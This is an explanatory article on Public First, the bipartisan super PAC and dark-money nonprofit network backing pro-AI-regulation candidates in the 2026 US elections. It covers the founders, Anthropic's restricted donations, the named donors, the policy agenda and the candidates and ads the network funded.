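# Public First: the super PAC network backing AI regulation in the 2026 US elections

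## Why Public First was founded and what it wants

Public First is a network of American political committees that backs candidates who favour regulating artificial intelligence. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, started it in late November 2025. They wanted to counter Leading the Future, a network that AI investors and executives had launched three months earlier to elect candidates who want lighter regulation.

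Three of the network's four parts are super PACs. Urwin explains in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that a super PAC is a political action committee that can take unlimited sums from individuals, unions and corporations, as long as none of the money goes to a candidate's campaign. It must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. It spends money on ads, mailers and texts that openly urge a vote for or against a candidate, and reports these "independent expenditures" to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson, supports Democrats. Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart, supports Republicans, and Public First PAC can support either.

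The fourth part, Public First Action, is the centre of the network. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. Such a group may do election work as long as that is not its primary activity, and it does not have to name its donors. When it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings list the nonprofit but not its donors, which is why this is called dark money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies uses this structure.

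### Leading the Future and the Fairshake model

Much of the dispute between the two networks concerns preemption, the power of a federal law or order to override state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate removed it after members of both parties objected.

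Leading the Future followed in August. Its launch release, reprinted that September in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), put initial commitments at more than $100 million and listed supporters including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China pull ahead, and the politicians behind them. Its two leaders, the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and the former Democratic aide Josh Vlasto, described a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and called their own side the counterforce, so both networks regard themselves as responding to the other side.

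Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future adopted Fairshake's method of raising far more than any one race could need, spending most of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and targeting a few hostile ones as a warning to others. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that by August 2024 Fairshake had also bought $12 million of ads for the Republican challenging Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Porter and Brown both lost. Conway, a Fairshake donor, was so angry about the Brown ads that he broke with the group by email, but a year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future.

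Fairshake's ads did not have to mention crypto. Daniel Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, published soon after the launch, that they praise or attack candidates over issues voters already care about, such as health care or inflation. The ads are really meant to show other politicians what happens to those on the wrong side. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at over $130 million, while CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) puts it at $200 million. CNBC treats the law that Congress then passed on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, as a result of the campaign. That link is hard to prove, but the strategy can work as long as politicians believe it.

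By late November 2025, Leading the Future had named Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards.

### The founders and the launch

Carson represented eastern Oklahoma for two terms as a moderate Democrat, then lost a 2004 Senate race. He went on to work in Navy weapons intelligence in Iraq, the Cherokee Nation's businesses and the Defense Department before becoming president of the University of Tulsa, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). While at Tulsa, he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy nonprofit that reports funding from philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. He left the university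 in May 2025 to run the nonprofit full time.

He calls himself a "super user" of language models, but his worries about AI range from children and students letting chatbots think for them to AI systems escaping human control. He has come to see these as connected, because harms that weaken institutions now leave society less able to cope with the larger danger later. In 2025 he campaigned against the ten-year moratorium, warning in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce AI Safety Laws* that it could eliminate transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists.

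Stewart came to the subject through national security. He told Deseret News (2026) that his time on the House Intelligence Committee had persuaded him that the United States must beat China in AI, and that the committee's part in approving Project Maven, which brought AI into military intelligence, had shown him the risks. He left Congress in 2023 to spend more time with his ailing wife. Six weeks before Public First appeared, he became chair of a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) quotes him saying that the team's approach drew on the Trump administration's AI plan. This role makes it hard to dismiss him as a Republican at odds with his party, although he told Deseret News that the White House's move against state AI rules had "disappointed" him.

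The best-supported starting date for the network is Tuesday 25 November 2025, though some accounts put it in December. The New York Times broke the story on 25 November, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*, and Citation Needed, a project that tracks election spending, gives the same date for the registration of Defending Our Values PAC. A news digest from the Institute for Family Studies also says the founders announced their plans on a Tuesday. The confusion probably arose partly because some coverage came out a few days later, including Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* on 1 December, and partly because the network's third super PAC registered later. The founders' press release mentioned only two, one for each party, and the bipartisan one registered on 12 December, according to Citation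 Needed.

According to Gizmodo's summary of the Times report, AI safety activists, employees of the AI company Anthropic, and donors with loose ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) had been discussing how to answer Leading the Future for some time before Public First was announced. They joked about calling the new group "z16a", a play on Andreessen Horowitz's nickname, "a16z". Carson wanted to raise about $50 million for the midterms and eventually match Leading the Future's $100 million.

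Meanwhile, the push for federal preemption of state AI laws had resumed. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes how a House Republican leader suggested adding the ban on state laws to the annual defence bill, a draft executive order with the same aim leaked, and President Trump then announced that an order was coming. The order he issued told federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or to withhold money from them. According to Gizmodo, one day before Public First became public, Leading the Future's advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for a federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

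### A promise to set against a threat

Carson's case for the network starts from the incentives of a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill. Most voters say they want AI regulated; NOTUS cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. But if few of them vote on the issue, the sponsor gains little at the polls. If a fund with $100 million may also attack the sponsor, even over an unrelated issue, sponsoring the bill becomes dangerous, while staying silent carries no such risk. The fund doesn't need to attack many legislators to deter the rest, because every member of Congress can see what happens to one.

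A second fund gives legislators less reason to fear an attack, because they can expect someone to pay for ads on their side. Once there is money on both sides, what voters want can matter again. Carson told NOTUS that the goal was to let candidates take up AI policy without fearing that a "Death Star" would show up at their door. By June 2026 this goal had become a pledge that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", in a release quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

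The pledge works only if politicians believe it, and the obvious way to convince them is to spend heavily wherever Leading the Future attacks. This is why a single House primary in Manhattan mattered so much. Molly White, an independent researcher, told NPR in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that one junior member would hardly affect legislation, but that whichever side won would use the victory to threaten other candidates. Bores lost the primary in June 2026 despite having support, and nervous legislators presumably want help that keeps them from losing.

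It is also unclear how frightened Congress was to begin with. The Senate rejected the moratorium before either network existed. A second attempt failed late in 2025, when Leading the Future already had its money and Public First had barely started. But members of Congress need less courage to vote down a bad bill than to sponsor a good one, and NPR found that federal AI legislation was still stalled in June 2026.

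### Could a smaller fund be enough?

Carson professed to be happy with the odds. "We have $50 million and 85% of the public sentiment," he told NOTUS, against $100 million and 15% for the other side. This flatters his position a little, since Gallup's figure was 80% and people who do not back regulation are not all on the industry's side. But Eth had reached a similar conclusion in more detail. He had earlier expected the AI industry to win roughly the political dominance that crypto enjoyed, and Public First changed his mind for six reasons:

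- Political money has diminishing returns. The first ads in a primary, which make an unknown candidate known, achieve more than later ones, and each side fights the most important races first. Half the money should therefore buy more than half the influence.
- With large donors on both sides, politicians will tend to go where the voters are, and support from Leading the Future may itself become a liability.
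- Most politicians privately lean towards regulation anyway, and many are fed up with Big Tech.
- Spending by either network draws attention to AI, so more people vote on the issue.
- Leading the Future has more causes to pay for, such as data centres and energy supply.
- Politicians had always known that the industry could spend heavily. A serious fund on the other side was news to them.

A year later, the gap in money had closed faster than Eth assumed. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) put spending by "pro-safety" PACs at nearly $28 million and by "pro-innovation" groups at $22 million. CNBC counted only the two main networks, to the end of June, and had Leading the Future ahead by $24 million to $20 million. The difference is probably due to smaller pro-safety committees outside Public First. Of the $23.3 million in independent expenditures listed in Citation Needed's *Public First*, $13.2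 million went to the Bores race, which is not how a group seeking the most effect per dollar would spend. Deterrence conflicts with thrift here, because a fund that has promised to defend whoever comes under attack has to keep spending even when another million dollars would achieve very little.

Eth read the public mood correctly. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the PACs had noticed how much people disliked AI. But the dislike extended beyond Leading the Future. When Defending Our Values PAC backed Representative Celeste Maloy in Utah, her primary opponent presented its support as proof that she was helping Anthropic shape its own regulation. Eth had expected voters to see one network as for the public and the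 other as against it, but Public First's link to an AI company made that distinction harder to draw.

There is less evidence for his other points. Deseret News reported that Defending Our Values PAC is neutral on data centres, which fits the idea of a network with fewer causes. AI did become a bigger issue, but Sledge attributes the outrage to data centres and threatened jobs, and there is no sign that the ads did much to cause it. Carson told CNBC in July 2026 that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them. He linked this to concern about powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable, so the release of these models may have contributed as much as the network's spending.

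### The policy agenda

The network's priorities appear in Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* and, through the questions it puts to candidates, in Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The main ones are these:

- AI developers should tell the public more about what they are doing.
- Congress should not preempt state AI laws without a strong federal standard to replace them.
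- The United States should control exports of advanced AI chips. Carson told Roll Call that he and Stewart would support candidates who oppose selling the best ones to China, which Trump had partly allowed late in 2025.
- Children need protection from online and AI-related harms. Public First Action's first ad, in February 2026, supported the Kids Online Safety Act of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.
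- Whistleblowers, meaning employees who report dangers inside AI companies, need legal protection.
- Regulation should cover the gravest misuses, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyber attacks. Stewart also wants developers to test models before release, so that the threats are known in advance.

Leading the Future agrees with some of this. It also favours protecting children online, and Vlasto told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and does not oppose state laws as such. Carson accepts preemption as "a natural part of our constitutional order" once Washington has a comprehensive federal approach. That first ad also supported Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, which would enact the national framework that the president called for in his order against state AI laws.

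The dispute is about how demanding the rules should be, as the RAISE Act shows. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to soften its reporting requirements and penalties before it became law. Leading the Future supported the softened version but still spent about $8 million, by CNBC's July 2026 count, against Bores, who had pushed for the stronger one. Public First wants the stronger kind of rule. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect a commercial motive because they think these policies would benefit Anthropic, the network's best-known donor.

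## Who pays for Public First and how the money moves

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, more than any other publicly named donor, but the terms of its gifts don't allow any of that money to go towards electing a candidate. Most of the money for the network's election ads came from donors whose names are not public.

### From a donor to an advertisement

A donor can give to one of the three super PACs or to the nonprofit, Public First Action, and this choice determines what the public can find out.

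Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC in his own name on 4 May 2026. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the super PAC's FEC filing for April to June, lists his name, employer and job and the date of the gift. The PAC had started April with about $446,000 and received no other large gift until 8 June. Between 22 May and 3 June it sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so at least $850,000 of that must have been Amodei's. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent money on ads, about four fifths of it in support of Alex Bores. Public First PAC passes money on to other groups and doesn't buy election ads itself. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC data, puts its independent expenditures at zero.

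Ad purchases are public too. A super PAC must report a large independent expenditure within 48 hours, or within 24 hours close to an election. Jobs and Democracy PAC filed some reports late in the spring, and the FEC wrote to it about them on 1 July. In Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the treasurer said that the committee had since tightened its procedures, and blamed two other discrepancies on the FEC's filing software.

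If Amodei had given to Public First Action instead, his name would not have appeared anywhere. The nonprofit could have passed the million to a super PAC under its own name, or spent it on polls, events or "issue ads", which discuss a subject and often praise a politician but don't ask for a vote. One of its ads in early 2026 told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him in support of AI safeguards. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, such ads don't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because they don't directly tell people how to vote.

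Issue ads still have to be reported to the FEC if they are "electioneering communications", which are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters shortly before an election. The FEC's profile of the nonprofit, *Public First Action Inc*, lists it as a filer of these reports, so at least some of its ads probably met the definition.

Far more money has come anonymously, through Public First Action. By 30 September 2026, the group had given about $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, by Transformer's count, and $1 million to Public First PAC. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that it also gave about $7.9 million to the Republican committee. These contributions total $24.3 million, or about 82% of what the three super PACs received, excluding transfers among themselves. Named individuals gave about $4.3 million. The remaining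 $1 million or so went to Jobs and Democracy PAC and does not appear in Transformer's list of top donors. Refunds from ad vendors may explain part of it.

### Fundraising totals

Public First Action does not have to itemise its income, so totals for the whole network come from the people who run it. In February 2026, when Anthropic gave its first $20 million, Carson told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million. In April he said it had more than $50 million in hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

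On 30 June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the increase to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that none of the new money came from Anthropic. Anthropic announced its second $20 million on 21 July. If these figures are right, the total passed $100 million that month, twice the network's original goal of $50 million.

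These claims are hard to check. When Transformer asked in April whether Carson's $50 million figure referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, and how much of it could go to elections, the group's spokesperson did not answer. FEC filings confirm only the money that reached the super PACs, about $29.7 million by the end of September. Citation Needed shows a lower total, $12.9 million, apparently because its list of donations lacks most of the nonprofit's transfers after April.

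### Anthropic's restricted $40 million

When Anthropic made its first gift, most reporters assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer found this assumption in Bloomberg, the Washington Post and its own earlier coverage. Anthropic's announcement had been vague about this, and neither the company nor Public First Action corrected the reports.

The restriction on the gift became public in April, when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had restricted its donation "from being used to influence federal elections". In July, Anthropic (2026) described the limit more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office and that both were solely for the nonprofit's "public education and policy mission".

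The money can still pay for a good deal, including polling, events and campaigns for particular bills. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what counts as influencing an election, so it is unclear whether its money could also pay for issue ads like the Gottheimer ad, which was about AI policy but also told New Jersey voters that they needed him.

In a second article that April, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only known donor. If the restriction kept all of Anthropic's money out of elections, then all $5.5 million must have been from other donors, none of whom had come forward.

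Citation Needed lists transfers of $50,000 on 24 December 2025 and $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February, which support the sum. Nearly all of it moved in the month of Anthropic's gift, so without the company's statement, readers would naturally have concluded that Anthropic's money had gone straight through. The same reasoning applied to the September figures gives $24.3 million from unnamed donors. The group could afford this by its own figures, because $80 million less Anthropic's first $20 million leaves $60 million from everyone else.

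The inference depends on Public First Action keeping to the restriction, which outsiders cannot verify. Some of the nonprofit's unnamed donors may also have given openly to a super PAC.

### Does the restricted money help in elections anyway?

Anthropic's money probably helps the super PACs indirectly. Public First Action would have wanted to pay for some polling, staff and issue ads anyway. If Anthropic covers those, more of the other donors' money can go to the super PACs.

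The tax rules add to this effect. Lawyers have usually taken the "primary activity" limit to mean that election work must stay below half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending. For every dollar Public First Action gives to a super PAC, it therefore has to spend a little more than a dollar on non-election work. If other donors provide $60 million and the nonprofit spends all of it, just under $30 million can go to elections. If it also spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, its total spending rises to $100 million and its election limit to just under $50 million. Each restricted dollar spent on public education thus raises the election limit by fifty cents.

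The $24.3 million that had reached the super PACs by September is below even the lower ceiling. On Carson's figures, the group could have made these transfers without Anthropic's money, but only if other donors had also funded a similar amount of educational work. Anthropic's $40 million alone is enough to cover that work. Transformer warned that Public First Action might have to keep its election spending well below half.

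Anthropic's name may also have helped Public First. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a fast-growing AI company made the network look like a credible opponent for Leading the Future, attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation. The misunderstanding was useful while it lasted, because the network's strategy depends on politicians believing that they will get help.

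According to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), the Public First network's super PACs had spent $26.8 million on candidates by 11 November, against $36.0 million by Leading the Future's. Public First was outspent, but by much less than Transformer had feared when it suggested, once the restriction was known, that Public First might be a "paper tiger".

### The named donors

These are the individuals who had given the three super PACs at least $10,000 by 30 September 2026, according to Transformer's tracker:

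| Donor | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
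| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 |

The largest gifts match Public First PAC's filing for April to June, which includes $1 million from Amodei, $999,900 from Lofgren, $500,000 from Kravec and $400,000 from Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs. Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave before April, so the filing doesn't list his gift. But its total for itemised donations in the year so far is exactly $500,000 higher than its total for the quarter, which fits his gift. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular".

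Anthropic employees gave about $3.4 million of the $4.3 million from named individuals. Five of them, Lofgren, Leike, Joseph, Woolverton and Kravec, gave Public First PAC a combined $2.4 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on the Bores primary that month. The donors very likely had that race in mind. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received more, nearly $10 million, from Public First Action in the same quarter.

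The list above could change, because donations made after September appear in later filings. The post-election reports cover 15 October to 23 November and were due in early December. The *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, is dated 3 December.

### Secrecy in a group that demands transparency

Public First Action's website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first policy issue. Transformer found the group's secrecy at odds with this and with the habits of the AI safety and effective altruism communities, which value openness and include many of the group's named donors. Voters who saw the ads could not find out who had paid for them.

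Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as is its general policy. Cohen defended the arrangement as "pretty standard", and Transformer agreed that it is not uncommon in Washington. Transformer also accepted that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes, since disclosure by AI companies helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while disclosure of campaign money helps prevent corruption.

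The distinction is fair, but it does not fully answer the complaint. AI companies could also say that their current disclosure is standard, and Public First wants the law to require more of them. The nonprofit is free to name donors who agree to it.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Some critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit its business. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center, goes further and treats Anthropic and its rivals as part of the same problem. It counts Anthropic, OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz among a small group of donors who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. It argues that these donors are leaving everyone else unheard, regardless of which rules the donors prefer. The study describes all this money as part of an effort to elect sympathetic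 candidates, but that description fits Anthropic's restricted gifts poorly.

Anthropic responds that the rules it wants would apply to Anthropic itself. In its July statement, the company called for developers to test models that could cause a catastrophe, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also wanted governments to have some way to slow or block the release of the most dangerous models. Carson has said that the network's support came from donors "both in-and-out of industry".

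A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to ask for a government power to block its own products. But Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both would hold back rivals, especially Chinese ones. Large companies can also afford testing and security more easily than small ones. Anthropic may sincerely believe in all of these policies, but most would also help its business.

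Carson's defence is harder to accept because other donors are anonymous. About $60 million of the money raised by June came from donors other than Anthropic itself, but nobody outside the group can tell how much of it came from the company's employees or investors. Anthropic's staff dominate among the known donors.

### The ban on contractor money

Federal contractors may not contribute to parties, political committees or candidates for federal office. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Soon after the network's launch, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* pointed out that Anthropic could get around the ban by giving to the nonprofit, which could then fund the super PACs under its own name.

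Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, told the newspaper that earmarking such a gift for a super PAC would be illegal, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Penalties can also be small. The commission fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle.

At the time, Carson would not promise to refuse money from Anthropic, saying that the network was a broad coalition with donors from both parties. The restriction on Anthropic's gifts is a much better answer. If Public First Action has respected it, none of the company's money has reached a super PAC, but the public has to take the two organisations' word for this. Amodei and his staff can still give their own money, because the ban covers only the company.

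### How Leading the Future's disclosure compares

Leading the Future is more open about its donors. Its main super PAC takes money directly from them and names them in its filings, which show that all of the $25 million it raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. In April, Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI-related nonprofit of its kind putting money into super PACs.

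Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, but its money flows in the opposite direction from Public First's, from the super PAC to the nonprofit. Transformer wrote that Build American AI almost certainly had other donors who remain anonymous. The nonprofit is not the network's main tool for influencing elections.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donate in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI maintain that it is staying out of the midterms. Amodei's $1 million donation similarly distances Anthropic from the super PACs. Perplexity is a government contractor, and a legally separate entity called Perplex AI gave $100,000 to Leading the Future. That donation is closer to what critics feared from Anthropic than anything in Public First's filings.

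The more serious complaint is about spending. On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to act against Think Big and American Mission, Leading the Future's super PACs for Democrats and Republicans respectively. According to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), each had paid virtually all of its money to a single company created shortly after the super PAC was. The group alleges these are shell companies set up to hide which firms make the ads and provide other services. If it is right, the public can see who funds Leading the Future but not where much of the money ends up.

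Public First PAC's filing, by contrast, itemizes payments to its lawyers, accountants and communications consultant. But the committee is small and buys no ads, so the comparison is weak. Jobs and Democracy PAC also had reporting problems, though late reports are a less serious fault than the concealment alleged against Leading the Future's affiliates. Public First is much less open about who funds it, since about four fifths of its super PACs' money came through a nonprofit that will not name its donors.

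## How it chose candidates and what it told voters

The network planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races, according to the Wikipedia article *Public First Action*. In July 2026, when it had entered 11 races, Carson told CNBC that it would spend in 50 to 60 by the end of the midterms. Citation Needed lists 14, with $23.3 million of spending in total. That list may lack a few races, because Transformer reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.5 million by 1 December 2026, which brings the total for the two partisan super PACs to about $26.4 million. The network probably still missed its target by a wide margin, unless Carson was also counting politicians whom Public First Action praised in issue ads.

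### The questionnaire and other tests

In February 2026 Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios, the questions cover AI's effects on workers and most of the network's policy priorities, including transparency and the balance between federal and state rules. The group also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic. A questionnaire backed by millions of dollars is a fairly good way to do that, because candidates who want the money need to take a position on AI.

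Leading the Future chooses candidates in much the same way. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt said in NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* that it looks for the most "pro-innovation" candidates by using its own questionnaire and reviewing their records and public statements.

Descriptions of what Public First was looking for vary. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that politicians who lead a push for AI regulation can count on the network's support. Stewart told Deseret News that the test was "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". Kovacevich's version is much stricter, since few politicians have led on AI regulation and newcomers have hardly had the chance, while almost any candidate could claim to favour privacy and protecting children.

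Having a separate super PAC for each party makes it easier to support candidates from both. Political ads must name the committee that paid for them, and Republican primary voters would presumably be wary of a group that also advertises for Democrats. Donors can also support one party without paying for the other. Leading the Future is set up the same way.

### Issue ads and election ads

The network's first two campaigns, both in February 2026, show the difference between an issue ad and an ad that urges a vote. In Tennessee, Public First Action promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework, in an ad that Urwin describes as thanking her. The ad was about legislation, though it may well have helped her campaign for governor.

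In Nebraska, Defending Our Values PAC backed the re-election of Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to keep advanced AI chips from foreign adversaries. It had spent about $250,000 on him by mid-April, according to Axios. This was an independent expenditure, openly meant to help him win.

Public First Action planned much more advertising of its own for the summer. In July it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The project began with more than $7 million of ads and featured Representative Byron Donalds of Florida and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. These were probably issue ads, at least in part, since Hawley was not up for election in 2026. Totals that cover only the super PACs exclude this spending, although the first $7 million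 is close to the $7.9 million that Defending Our Values PAC had spent on all its races by 1 December, by Transformer's count.

### The candidates

After the Bores race, the largest items in Citation Needed's tally are these:

| Candidate | Race | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina, 4th district | Support | $1.6 million |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas, 35th district | Support | $1.5 million |
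| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah, 3rd district | Support | $998,700 |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, 2nd district | Support | $959,900 |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida, 25th district | Support | $857,400 |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma, Senate | Support | $808,300 |
| Daniel Franzese (R) | Florida, 25th district | Oppose | $740,300 |

Outside the Bores race, the network spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. It spent nothing on attacking Democrats.

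Foushee sat on the House's bipartisan AI task force, which is the clearest reason the network chose her. Her primary opponent, the county commissioner Nida Allam, ran to her left and wanted a moratorium on data centres. Foushee had called for rules on their energy use and environmental effects, but she left a disputed local project to local officials. Helping the candidate who was softer on data centres was awkward for a network that wants stricter AI rules, although Public First's agenda is more about AI models than data centres. Allam attacked Foushee over the AI money, and the progressive group Justice Democrats ran an ad about it.

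The candidates the network backed in Texas had quite different views on AI. By mid-March 2026, the Texas Tribune reported, Defending Our Values PAC had spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz, an Air Force veteran running for an open seat near San Antonio. On his website, he called for stronger chip export controls and better security at AI labs, both close to Public First's positions. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent nearly $150,000 on Colin Allred, a former congressman from Dallas who wanted a federal framework that leaves state AI laws in place. His opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, also wanted Congress to regulate AI, so the two did not differ starkly on the issue. She did object to his campaign's chatbot, which took the form of his puppy, saying it spread misinformation about his record.

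Defending Our Values PAC's support for Alex Mealer, an Army veteran running in the Houston area, is harder to explain. The PAC spent about $234,000 on her. She told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules with safeguards and looked forward to turning President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws in favour of a "minimally burdensome national standard". That does not sound like the strong federal standard Public First requires in exchange for accepting preemption.

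Maloy had done some work on AI policy. According to Deseret News, she acted as a go-between for Utah's leaders and the White House after the administration blocked an attempt to require risk disclosures for new models. She had also been Stewart's chief legal counsel before winning his old seat in Congress. Stewart said that she was interviewed like any other candidate. In *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times report from June 2026, Wieder quotes her primary opponent, Phil Lyman, wondering whether Stewart is "still really controlling that seat". The network told Wieder that it backed Maloy as "someone who's worked the issue". That may be true, but Stewart's committee spent nearly $1 million on a candidate who used to work for him.

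Singer, a three-term mayor of Boca Raton, has the least obvious connection to AI. Scott Singer for Congress' *Memo* (2026), posted publicly on 15 July, lists "What Voters Need to Know" about him: he cut taxes, supports deporting violent illegal immigrants and wants to ban members of Congress from trading stocks. It also calls Franzese a hypocrite and specifies which Republican primary voters should receive mail, texts and streaming ads. It does not mention AI. Super PACs are not allowed to coordinate with a campaign, but they can use what it publishes, and campaigns commonly use such memos to show them what would help.

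On 27 July Defending Our Values PAC (2026) reported spending $4,390.20 on mailers for Singer and the same amount on mailers against Franzese, probably two halves of one mailing. Its total spending on the race was then under $33,000. By early August the total was $1.48 million, according to Transformer, with $765,000 for Singer and $716,000 against Franzese. Mail was among the requests in the memo, but the filing does not prove that the PAC was following the memo. According to the memo, Singer is also chairman of the mayors' council at the America First Policy Institute, the think tank where Stewart chairs the AI team.

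### What the ads talked about

Defending Our Values PAC showed Republican voters in Utah an ad quoting Trump's assurance that Maloy "will never let you down". In North Carolina, Jobs and Democracy PAC presented Foushee as a progressive who fought immigration raids and held Trump accountable. In Manhattan, it warned of "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" (ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency). Public First Action funds both super PACs, so a single anonymous donor may have helped pay for both the ad quoting Trump's praise of Maloy and the attacks on Trump's immigration policy.

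*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found the same split in ads for De La Cruz and Allred. Leading the Future's ads also split this way, with its Democratic super PAC telling Utah voters that Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA" and its Republican one calling Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior".

Most of the super PAC ads did not mention AI. NBC News found no reference to it in either network's ads for the first primaries of 2026, and in March the Texas Tribune reported that most of the ads in Texas left it out. Wieder wrote in June that both networks had largely avoided the subject. The day before the general election, Koltai reached a similar conclusion after analysing more than 300 online video campaigns.

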